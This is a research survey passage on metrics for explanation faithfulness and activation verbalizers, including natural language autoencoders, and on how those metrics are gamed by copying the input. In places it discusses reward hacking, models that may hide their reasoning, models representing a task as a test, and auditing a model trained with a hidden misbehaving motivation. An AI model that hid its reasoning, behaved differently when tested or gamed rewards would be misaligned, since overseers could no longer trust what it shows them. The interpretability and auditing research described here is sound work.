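Jiang and colleagues released code for RORA that trains four models in sequence: one to mark words, one to rewrite them, the evaluator and the baseline. Only the baseline can be reused across sources of explanations, so a developer comparing five sources would train 16 models. The developer would also need explanations from each source for both the training and test questions, along with the correct answers. RORA therefore can't score an explanation on its own if it explains an answer to a new kind of question.

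The developer must also be able to train the evaluator, which in most cases rules out the strongest commercial models. As with RQ, a strong evaluator limits how high an explanation can score, because the evaluator may answer correctly without any explanation.

Jiang and colleagues state that RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is factual or consistent. In one of their examples, the question is whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, and the answer is "true". One of the model explanations gives the wall's length as 1,948 km and the teams' homes as Los Angeles and Chicago. The wall is several times longer than that, and the two cities are about 2,800 km apart, so the stated length would make the answer false. RORA isn't designed to detect this, because an evaluator can learn, without comparing the distances, that texts of this kind usually accompany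 a "true" answer.

### Since 2024

RORA doesn't seem to have a published replication or direct successor. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys metrics for the reasoning that language models write before an answer. Its discussion of V-information cites REV and a related metric for chains of reasoning, but not RORA.

*Chart-RVR* (2025) still uses the unprotected formula. It scores a model's reasoning about charts by how much the reasoning raises the log probability that a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, assigns to the right answer. The formula is the same as in RORA's ablation, except that the evaluator receives no special training. It has no term for leakage, so reasoning that merely states the right answer could score very well.

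A remedy that needs no retraining is to detect leaks and discard the affected scores. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for a metric that gives another model the first part of a reasoning text. It uses text patterns to find leaked answers to mathematics problems, and a language model to find them in multiple-choice science and law-school admission questions. On hand-labelled sentences, the detectors' F1 scores, which account for both missed leaks and false alarms, were 0.82 for mathematics, 0.75 for science and 0.70 for law-school admission questions. This approach suits long texts in which the answer appears only near the end. It would be of little use for ECQA or e-SNLI, where nearly every good explanation mentions the answer and few would be left to score.

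Researchers have taken the idea behind RORA further in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training and often reward superficial features. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a reward model so that its scores would stay the same if only a feature such as length changed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers to be better or worse in specific respects. It also pairs answers with an unrelated question and labels them as tied. If a reward model had been giving higher scores to answers with bullet points, these ties would train it not to do so when the content is irrelevant.

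## Passing a faithfulness test by repeating the input

The metrics discussed so far measure what a reader can learn about an answer from an explanation. Faithfulness metrics measure how accurately the explanation describes what caused the model to give that answer. Copying the whole question into the explanation guarantees a pass on the best-known faithfulness test, while stating the answer doesn't help. Metrics based on simulatability use a copy of the question only as a control that should score zero, although one scored highly on REV.

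### The Counterfactual Test

Researchers usually don't know the true causes of a language model's answer, so they have nothing to compare its explanation with. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, get around this problem by adding a cause themselves. Their Counterfactual Test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
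2. The researchers insert a word or short phrase into the question and run the model again.
3. If the answer changes, they take the inserted text to be a cause of the new answer. If it doesn't change, the insertion provides no evidence about the explanation.
4. If the answer has changed and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted text, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one of their examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", with the explanation "A man is not a tall person." Adding "blue" presumably caused the change, but the explanation doesn't mention the colour.

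The third step assumes that the insertion changed the answer directly, but it might have done so indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the question. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it to be rare.

They looked for insertions in two ways. They trained an editor, adapted from MiCE, to write words likely to produce a chosen answer, and they put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. They tested four set-ups of T5-Base on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, a dataset in which the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. With both methods combined, the test caught at least one unfaithful explanation for up to 37% of the examples in e-SNLI, 52% in ComVE and 59% in CoS-E.

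Atanasova and colleagues state that a model with a perfect result may still give unfaithful explanations. But they also suggest that it could be evidence of faithfulness if the editor finds few insertions that the explanations fail to mention.

### Copying the input

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can get a perfect result by repeating its entire input as the explanation. The copy reveals nothing about the model's reasoning, but it always contains the inserted word because that word is part of the new input.

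Many vacuous baselines pass the test because they repeat the input, including any inserted word. For example, if researchers insert "old" into a question about how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, the restatement becomes "An old dog is likely to communicate with another dog with a bark." On e-SNLI, a sentence that joins the whole premise to the whole hypothesis with "implies" contains any word inserted into either. The uninformative explanations of this kind that Camburu and colleagues rejected would therefore pass.

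A second test by Atanasova and colleagues has a similar weakness. It turns the explanation into a new input and checks that the model still gives the same answer. On e-SNLI, it uses the explanations' templates to build this input, so "X is the same as Y" becomes the premise X and the hypothesis Y. If an explanation puts the full original sentences into this template, the new input is identical to the old one and the model should give the same answer. Siegel and colleagues later found the same weakness in tests that ask a model to name or redact the words that mattered to its answer. The model can choose every word unless the test limits the number.

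Some tests also reward a model whose answers never change. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compared several tests on 11 models. One of these tests adds a misleading hint to the question and counts an explanation as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it. GPT-2, the weakest model, scored 99% or 100% on three tasks because it was insensitive to the hints. The Counterfactual Test has this weakness only if researchers report unfaithful explanations as a share of all examples. If they count only examples where the answer changed, a model that ignores every insertion gets no score.

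Suppose that researchers make 1,000 insertions and 20 of them change the model's answer. A model that copies its input into its explanation mentions all 20, so it scores 1.0. A second model mentions 15 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980, so it scores only 0.75. But only the second model's explanations help identify which insertions changed the answer. Of the 113 inserted words it mentions, 15 (about 13%) changed the answer. For the copying model the figure is 2%, the same as for all insertions, because it mentions every inserted word.

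### Counting the words that didn't matter

Siegel and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation must mention influential words more often than words without influence. The simplest measure of this is the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no quantities. Here they are whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Let a be the number of insertions that changed the answer and that the explanation mentions, b the number mentioned that changed nothing, c the number left out that changed the answer, and d the number left out that changed nothing:

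φ = (ad − bc) / √[ (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) ]

For the second model, this is (15 × 882 − 98 × 5) / √(113 × 887 × 20 × 980), or about 0.29.

For the copying model, c and d are both zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and the score is undefined. Correlation measures how two quantities vary together, but the copies mention every insertion, so the mentions don't vary. LAS is also undefined when every explanation leaks the label. Any random variation in the mentions makes the correlation zero, as the middle row of the table shows.

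| Explanation | Mentions of the 20 insertions that changed the answer | Mentions of the other 980 | Counterfactual Test | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the input | 20 | 980 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Copy that omits a random tenth of the words | 18 | 882 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Selective explanation | 15 | 98 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Zero is also a sensible value for the full copy, since a full copy conveys no more about causes than a partial copy. Researchers should set this value explicitly, because if they drop undefined results before averaging, a model that copies its input on some datasets will not be penalized for copying.

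The test that Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2024, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), uses a finer measure of an insertion's effect. They objected that the original test treats a change in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as important, because it can change the model's first choice, but ignores a change from 1% to 49%. The CCT therefore uses the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the insertion, P, and after it, Q:

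TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum covers every possible answer y. In one example, the premise has people riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, which gives a distance of 0.70. The new explanation was that the horses are not scrawny because they are joyous. The reasoning is odd, but the explanation includes the influential word.

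The CCT score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It runs from −1 to 1. To reach the maximum, a model has to mention the insertions with large effects and leave out the rest.

### ECQA under the old test and the new

Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered before explaining.

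| Dataset | Unfaithful on the Counterfactual Test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA's explanations look the most faithful on the old test and the least faithful on the new one. The model usually mentioned the inserted words that changed its answer, but only because it mentioned most inserted words. Siegel and colleagues suggest it did so because ECQA explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question. Their prompts contained 20 human explanations from the dataset, and the model imitated them. It therefore came close to the copying strategy even though nobody had trained it to do well on the test.

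The old test ranked explanations on ECQA as the most faithful for all three model sizes, whether the model answered first or explained first. Under the new test, ECQA had the lowest correlation in four of these six comparisons. ComVE had a slightly lower one in the other two, where the two smaller models answered first.

The original test remains in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it to the same three datasets and calculates two percentages of unfaithful explanations. A model that copied its input would score a perfect 0% on both.

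### A definition of gameability

Siegel and colleagues had written in 2024 that nobody could trivially game the CCT. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, turned this claim into a definition that applies to other metrics too. Let E measure whether an explanation mentions an insertion, and let I measure the insertion's effect on the answer. A metric is α-gameable on a dataset if some model meets two conditions:

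- E and I are statistically independent, so knowing whether the explanation mentions a word says nothing about the word's effect.
- The model's expected score is at least α as the number of examples grows without limit.

Gameability is the score that explanations can get while carrying no information about what the metric is meant to measure. A vacuous baseline provides the same kind of evidence about a metric of explanatory quality, but it is one particular text, while the definition of gameability covers every possible model.

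The first theorem is that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable on all datasets. The proof uses a model that picks its answers at random and copies its input as the explanation. Some answers change after an insertion because they are random, and these are the cases the test scores. The copy mentions every insertion, so the expected score is 1, even though the inserted words had no effect on the answers.

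The second theorem is that the CCT is at most 0-gameable. If E and I are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so their covariance is zero. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

ρ = Cov(E, I) / (σ_E σ_I)

It is therefore zero as well, and the measured correlation approaches this value as the number of examples grows.

This proof works only if both standard deviations are above zero. A full copy makes σ_E zero, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the strategy that motivated the CCT, and Siegel and colleagues don't treat this case separately. The gap is small, because the scores of near-copies approach zero and a full copy's undefined score isn't above zero. But the theorem holds for full copies only in that sense, or if they are given a score of zero by convention.

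The third theorem gives the same limit for the phi-CCT, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2025 as a simpler version of the CCT. It uses whether the model's first choice changed instead of how much its probabilities changed, so its score is the φ of the example above. Researchers can therefore use it to test commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. The simplification seems to lose little information, since the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT scores across the settings Siegel and colleagues tested, while the original Counterfactual Test accounted for only 9%.

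### Short explanations and rare effects

The 2025 experiments covered 75 language models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of the three datasets. Siegel and colleagues found a different problem with correlation in these experiments. Qwen 2.5 72B's explanations appeared more faithful when they told it to be concise than when they told it to be comprehensive.

The cause is that random insertions seldom change an answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen's. Call the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention the true positive rate (TPR), and the share of the others that they mention the false positive rate (FPR). The TPR is also the score on the original Counterfactual Test. If k is the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others, then

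φ = √k (TPR − FPR) / √[ (k·TPR + FPR)(k(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR) ]

In the invented example, the second model has a TPR of 0.75, an FPR of 0.10 and a φ of 0.29. If half of the insertions had changed its answer instead of 2%, φ would have been about 0.66 with the same TPR and FPR. A researcher could therefore raise the score by choosing more disruptive insertions, even if the model explained itself no more selectively.

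When influential insertions are rare, φ also penalises unnecessary mentions much more heavily than omissions. Suppose a third model's explanation mentions only 8 of the 20 influential words and 10 of the other 980. Its φ is 0.41, well above the fuller explanation's 0.29. Whether the shorter explanation is better depends on the reader. Someone looking for signs of bias would probably prefer to see 15 of the 20 influential words along with some irrelevant ones.

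Siegel and colleagues address this problem with F-AUROC, which treats an explanation as a classifier for influential words. They ask the same model for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot each level's true positive rate (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis). They add the corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0), then draw the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The score is the area of this shape, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.

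With only one level of detail, the area is ½ (1 + TPR − FPR). The fuller explanation then scores 0.825 and the terse one 0.695, whereas φ ranks the terse one higher. A model that could produce both on request would score about 0.84. The share of influential insertions isn't in the formula, so a low share no longer distorts the result, although it still makes the TPR harder to estimate.

F-AUROC also handles full copies without a special rule. A copy mentions every insertion, so its point is the corner (1, 1), which is already in the shape, and its score is 0.5, the lowest possible. The fourth theorem extends this to all explanations in which mentions are independent of effects. Their TPR and FPR approach the same value, so their points approach the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their scores approach 0.5.

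Because of the floor, a model that mentions irrelevant words more often than influential ones also scores 0.5. Its points fall below the diagonal, where they add nothing to the area. This is a drawback because the model's explanations are worse than uninformative for a reader who trusts them. The phi-CCT would give the model a negative score.

### Model size

Within each model family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. Every faithfulness metric in the study also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC was the most closely associated with it. The F-AUROC trend is more convincing than a trend in correlation alone would be, because larger models might have scored higher on correlation only by writing explanations of a more favourable length.

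Other studies found a less consistent trend. Parcalabescu and Frank saw no relation with size among models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, though they used different tests and only 100 examples per task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models by measuring how well their explanations help another model predict their behaviour. Scores rose with size throughout the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among the commercial models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of capability.

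Even a clear trend may not mean that larger models are better at reporting their own reasoning. Siegel and colleagues point out that common-sense tasks may have one natural solution. A capable model will tend to use it, and a model trained to write explanations that people find plausible will tend to describe it. The explanation then matches the model's reasoning even if the model has no access to the causes of its answer. Siegel and colleagues suggest, but did not run, tests that would separate these possibilities, using tasks with several plausible routes to the answer or tasks where the model has a reason to hide how it reached its answer.

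### Strategies that the theorems don't cover

A proof that a metric resists one trivial strategy doesn't show that it resists others. The theorems about the CCT, phi-CCT and F-AUROC cover every strategy in which mentions are independent of effects. They don't apply to a model that has some information about which words matter but uses it only to raise its score.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that a model trained on these metrics might learn, for example, to mention only adjectives and adverbs in its explanations, since the tests insert no other words, or to give bare lists of words. To score well, the model would have to list only the adjectives and adverbs that affected its answer. If it listed all of those in the input, every inserted word would appear in the explanation, as in a copy, and the correlation would again be undefined. A selective list could get a perfect score while omitting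 every noun, verb and piece of background knowledge that the answer depended on, and without explaining how any of the listed words mattered.

An explanation might also get a moderate score from general knowledge of language alone. If strange words change a model's answers more often than ordinary ones do, an explanation that mentions whichever word looks out of place will correlate with the effects. It would score about as well for any other model that strange words affect, so it would reveal little about this one.

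The tests also use a crude check for mentions. They look for the inserted word or another form of it, so they miss synonyms, and they count an explanation that mentions the word only to call it irrelevant. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors. Inserting one word at a time also misses redundant causes. If the question already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, inserting a second one will change little, even if the model relies on both.

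Parcalabescu and Frank argue more generally that tests of this kind measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another, because they don't examine the processes inside the model. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes whose outputs happen to agree. Siegel and colleagues reply that when an inserted word changes the answer, it shows that the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context. They add that looking inside a model can also mislead, since one method for extracting a model's knowledge from its internal activations often picked up unrelated features. Their reply justifies using insertions as evidence about causes, but it doesn't show that a good score on such a test means the explanation came from the same process as the answer.

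### Comparing with another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues, who include Siegel, stopped using random insertions in their 2026 study because these often produce irrelevant or unnatural questions. They take pairs of similar cases from real datasets, such as two patients whose records differ in at most two features. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient's record, the tested model's answer about that patient and the second patient's record. It then predicts the tested model's answer about the second patient, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

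NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Copying the input should get no credit under normalised simulatability gain (NSG), as with other simulatability metrics. A vacuous baseline should also score about zero, because the metric's predictor has already seen the original answer. The tested models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%.

A positive score could still come from an explanation that would fit any sensible model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This control is more demanding than a restatement because the replacement contains real reasons, but the model that wrote it had no access to the tested model's reasoning.

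| Tested models | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the score doesn't depend on such knowledge.

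Researchers can test a faithfulness metric with a similar comparison if they know which of two explanations is more faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measures how often a metric gives the higher score to the faithful explanation in such pairs. Suppose a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it represents her as a singer. An explanation about the number of albums she has sold would then be unfaithful. A copy of the question could replace the unfaithful explanation, and the original Counterfactual Test would never score the copy below the faithful explanation.

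## Text descriptions of activations that only repeat the input

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Activations carry what the model has computed so far, but people can't read them directly. A verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into text. Researchers hope this text will reveal things the model leaves out of its answers, such as a hidden aim.

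A description is vacuous here if it only repeats the model's input. Anyone who runs a verbalizer can usually read the input too, so the test is whether the description contains anything about the model that a reader couldn't get from the input alone.

A description that only repeats the input may be accurate but add little. The model computes its activations from the input, so they often encode much of it. If a model is reading about Korean royal records, "the text concerns Korean royal records" may correctly describe both the text and the activation. An auditor who has the text learns almost nothing from that description except that the activation encodes the topic.

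### Answering from the input alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested verbalizers against a baseline that receives only the input. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

They used six fact-retrieval tasks from earlier work on verbalizers. In one, the model under study (the target) reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbalizer must name the country's currency from the target's activations. They compared two methods:

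- Patchscopes inserts the activation of the last token into a model that is reading a prompt such as "The name of the city is". It needs no training if the target and the verbalizer are the same model.
- Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all the tokens from one layer. It first fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

The baseline was the same language model without this fine-tuning. It received the input text and the question but no activations. The target and verbalizer were either both copies of Llama 3.1 8B or both copies of Ministral 8B. An output counted as correct if its first 20 tokens contained the right answer.

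| Task | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: input only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: input only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food and country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
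| Product and company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star and constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method beat the baseline with either model. Patchscopes did much worse, even though Li and colleagues inserted each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a response as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer.

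The averages hide some differences. With Llama, LIT significantly outperformed the baseline on both tasks about athletes, which have the most examples. If every example counted equally, LIT would lead by about 0.71 to 0.66 with Llama, while the baseline would still lead by 0.69 to 0.66 with Ministral. LIT's advantage on the athlete tasks may come partly from its fine-tuning, which teaches it to answer briefly. A wordier model may not reach the answer within 20 tokens.

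Matching scores show that these tasks can't be used to tell whether a verbalizer reports the target's knowledge or its own. They don't prove that the verbalizers ignored the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that such tasks can test only whether the activations retain information about the input, not whether the target has added anything to it.

### Recovering the input

Unlike the baseline, the verbalizers did not receive the input text, so Li and colleagues tested how much of the text the activations contain. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave each reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which received no activations.

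Given the activations of all the tokens, this procedure averaged 0.64 across the six tasks, the same as LIT and as Llama given the original text. Given a single activation, it averaged about 0.3 with the better of two reconstruction models, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer of Llama. When Li and colleagues limited it to one attempt, using the activation from layer 15, it averaged about 0.1.

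A verbalizer could therefore do well on these tasks by recovering the input and then answering from its own knowledge. The scores are compatible with this, but the experiment doesn't show that verbalizers work this way.

### When the two models know different things

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the target facts that the verbalizer didn't know. They invented people, gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned the target on made-up biographies and interviews. In one version of the data, the attributes fitted the stereotypes that go with each name. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. A third used fantasy people with fantasy attributes.

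| Accuracy in naming the country (Llama) | Fits the name | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Input only | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

LIT did well only when it could infer the country from the name. When the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones. On the fantasy data, both methods scored zero for all six attributes.

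A score of zero could also mean that the activations the verbalizer read did not contain the facts. The target had learned them but might retrieve them only in later layers. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the target's activations, using a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The classifiers were right 18% to 38% of the time, compared with at least 10% for guessing, so the facts were hard to extract even with a method designed to find them.

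The reverse experiment avoids this difficulty. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the fantasy facts. A verbalizer that only reported what was in the activations should have scored zero, but LIT averaged about 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. When both models had been trained on the facts, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35. Training the target therefore made no visible difference, and the verbalizers attributed to the target facts it had never been trained on.

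These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly tested question answering. Li and colleagues still consider verbalization promising, but they want tests that control for the source of the knowledge.

### Natural language autoencoders

A question can prompt a verbalizer to guess, so another approach asks no specific question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced this method at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that train together:

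1. The verbalizer receives one activation, h, and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation, ĥ.
3. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h, while the reconstructor learns to reduce the remaining distance.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

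Before this joint training, both models go through a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text that led to each activation and summarizes the features a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the joint training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned during the warm start.

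The score doesn't require a description to be readable or true, or to add anything to the input. The complete input would be an ideal description, because the reconstructor is a copy of the target's layers up to the one under study, and those layers would produce the original activation from the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this risk and call it "input inversion". Their descriptions sometimes quote the input, but quotations don't dominate. They also point out that descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, which is too few to copy many of the inputs in full. However, a partial copy may be enough for a high score.

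Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five tasks. The tests can therefore be used to compare NLAs, but they can't show that an NLA reveals more than the model's input does.

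### Training a verbalizer to quote

An informal experiment in 2026 tested how well quoting the input scores on reconstruction. It followed up on work that applied Anthropic's published code to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenter trained one NLA in the usual way and another whose warm start taught it to quote the last 64 tokens of the input.

After the warm start, the second reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the exact 64 tokens. But its verbalizer was very bad at producing those tokens from the activation, so the full process reached only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary NLA. Joint training then raised the quoting NLA's FVE to 0.67, which the experimenter described as indistinguishable from the ordinary NLA's. An ordinary NLA in the earlier work had reached 0.70.

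The trained verbalizer still didn't quote accurately. For a passage from Aristophanes about learning from enemies, which broke off at "it will be better for", it produced an old-fashioned passage about friendship that ended with the same words. For a text about paleo recipes, it invented other recipe text and again got the last token right. These imitations scored as well as ordinary descriptions, and the exact quotation scored higher than either. The 0.81 came from a different reconstructor at an earlier stage of training, so the comparison isn't exact, and the experimenter had limited confidence in such a quick test.

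The earlier work showed that false descriptions can score well. For one NLA's warm start, Claude wrote deliberately false statements loosely related to the input. After joint training, this NLA had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one. Yet a judge model considered only 0.7% of this NLA's claims about the text plausible. The ordinary NLA's claims weren't much better, at 7.6%, down from 21% before joint training.

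A few accurate words at the end may account for much of the score. Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly, even when told to make every statement false. The final paragraph of each summary describes the last token, and another NLA whose warm start used only that paragraph reached 0.67.

Training on the score does remove some kinds of empty text. In another run, every summary in the warm start ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." It disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps of joint training. The sentence took up space but was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor tell them apart. A quotation from the input helps because it changes with the activation.

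### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a general account of the problem by distinguishing the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises what the activation does. One of their examples describes a state as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

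In the extreme case, the description is a copy of the input, which can identify an activation almost perfectly without characterising it at all. There is a similar argument against scoring an explanation by how well it identifies the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the score is sensitive to truth. They found that deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and that deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. But both effects were noisy, and all the claims were about the input. Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern reflects how close a claim is to the text's content, not whether it is true. They also note that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although a score sensitive to truth should have reduced it.

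Their argument concerns the reconstruction score alone, and they acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good score as proof. The case studies in the NLA paper test descriptions in other ways, such as changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the NLA's description suggested that the couplet would end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme about half the time. Unlike a reconstruction score, such tests can support a claim about what an activation does.

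Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the identifying and characterising parts separately, and marking the characterising part as a hypothesis until it passes an independent test. They warn that such tests are hardest where NLAs would be most useful, because nobody can directly observe whether a model is hiding an aim.

### Evidence that goes beyond the input

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where the descriptions contain information that isn't in the input. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before any plausible clue in the prompt. They rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English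 with answers left in the original language.

NLAs also suggest that Claude sometimes represents a task as a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure and found that it was higher for tests than for real use. It tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and it rose or fell when they shifted the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with testing.

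The first two checks change the input, so a verbalizer that only detected test-like text would also pass them. The third is more informative because it leaves the prompt unchanged, which shows that the descriptions respond to the activations. However, Šekrst and Geld point out that the activations might represent something like an artificial prompt style rather than a belief about being tested.

In another experiment, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. According to Anthropic, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. The model's input didn't reveal the motivation, so restating the input couldn't have produced this result. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights may have already contained information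 about the motivation. As in the reverse experiment by Li and colleagues, some of the descriptions might have come from the verbalizer's weights. An auditor could still use that information to investigate the model, but it wouldn't show what a particular activation contained.

Anthropic says that NLA descriptions can contain invented details, and that false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to detect than those about its input. Its researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm findings by other methods.

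Testing different models on the same text separates the activation's effect from the input's more directly. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with fine-tuned models that each hint at a different secret word without saying it. With the same prompt, the same verbalizer gave three different answers for three versions of one base model. Repeating the prompt couldn't have produced those differences. The verbalizer was trained only on the base model, so its own weights are also unlikely to have supplied the secret words.

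Designers of other verbalizers have also tried to exclude input reading. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains verbalizers to answer questions about activations and evaluates them on tasks that require information absent from the input text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) still found, in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, that these verbalizers were hard to evaluate because they might be reconstructing the text.

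Even when all the information comes from the input, a verbalizer can make it easier to use. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares an NLA with an input-only baseline on tasks such as identifying the native language of people who wrote essays in English. Qwen3-8B was given either the text itself or the NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

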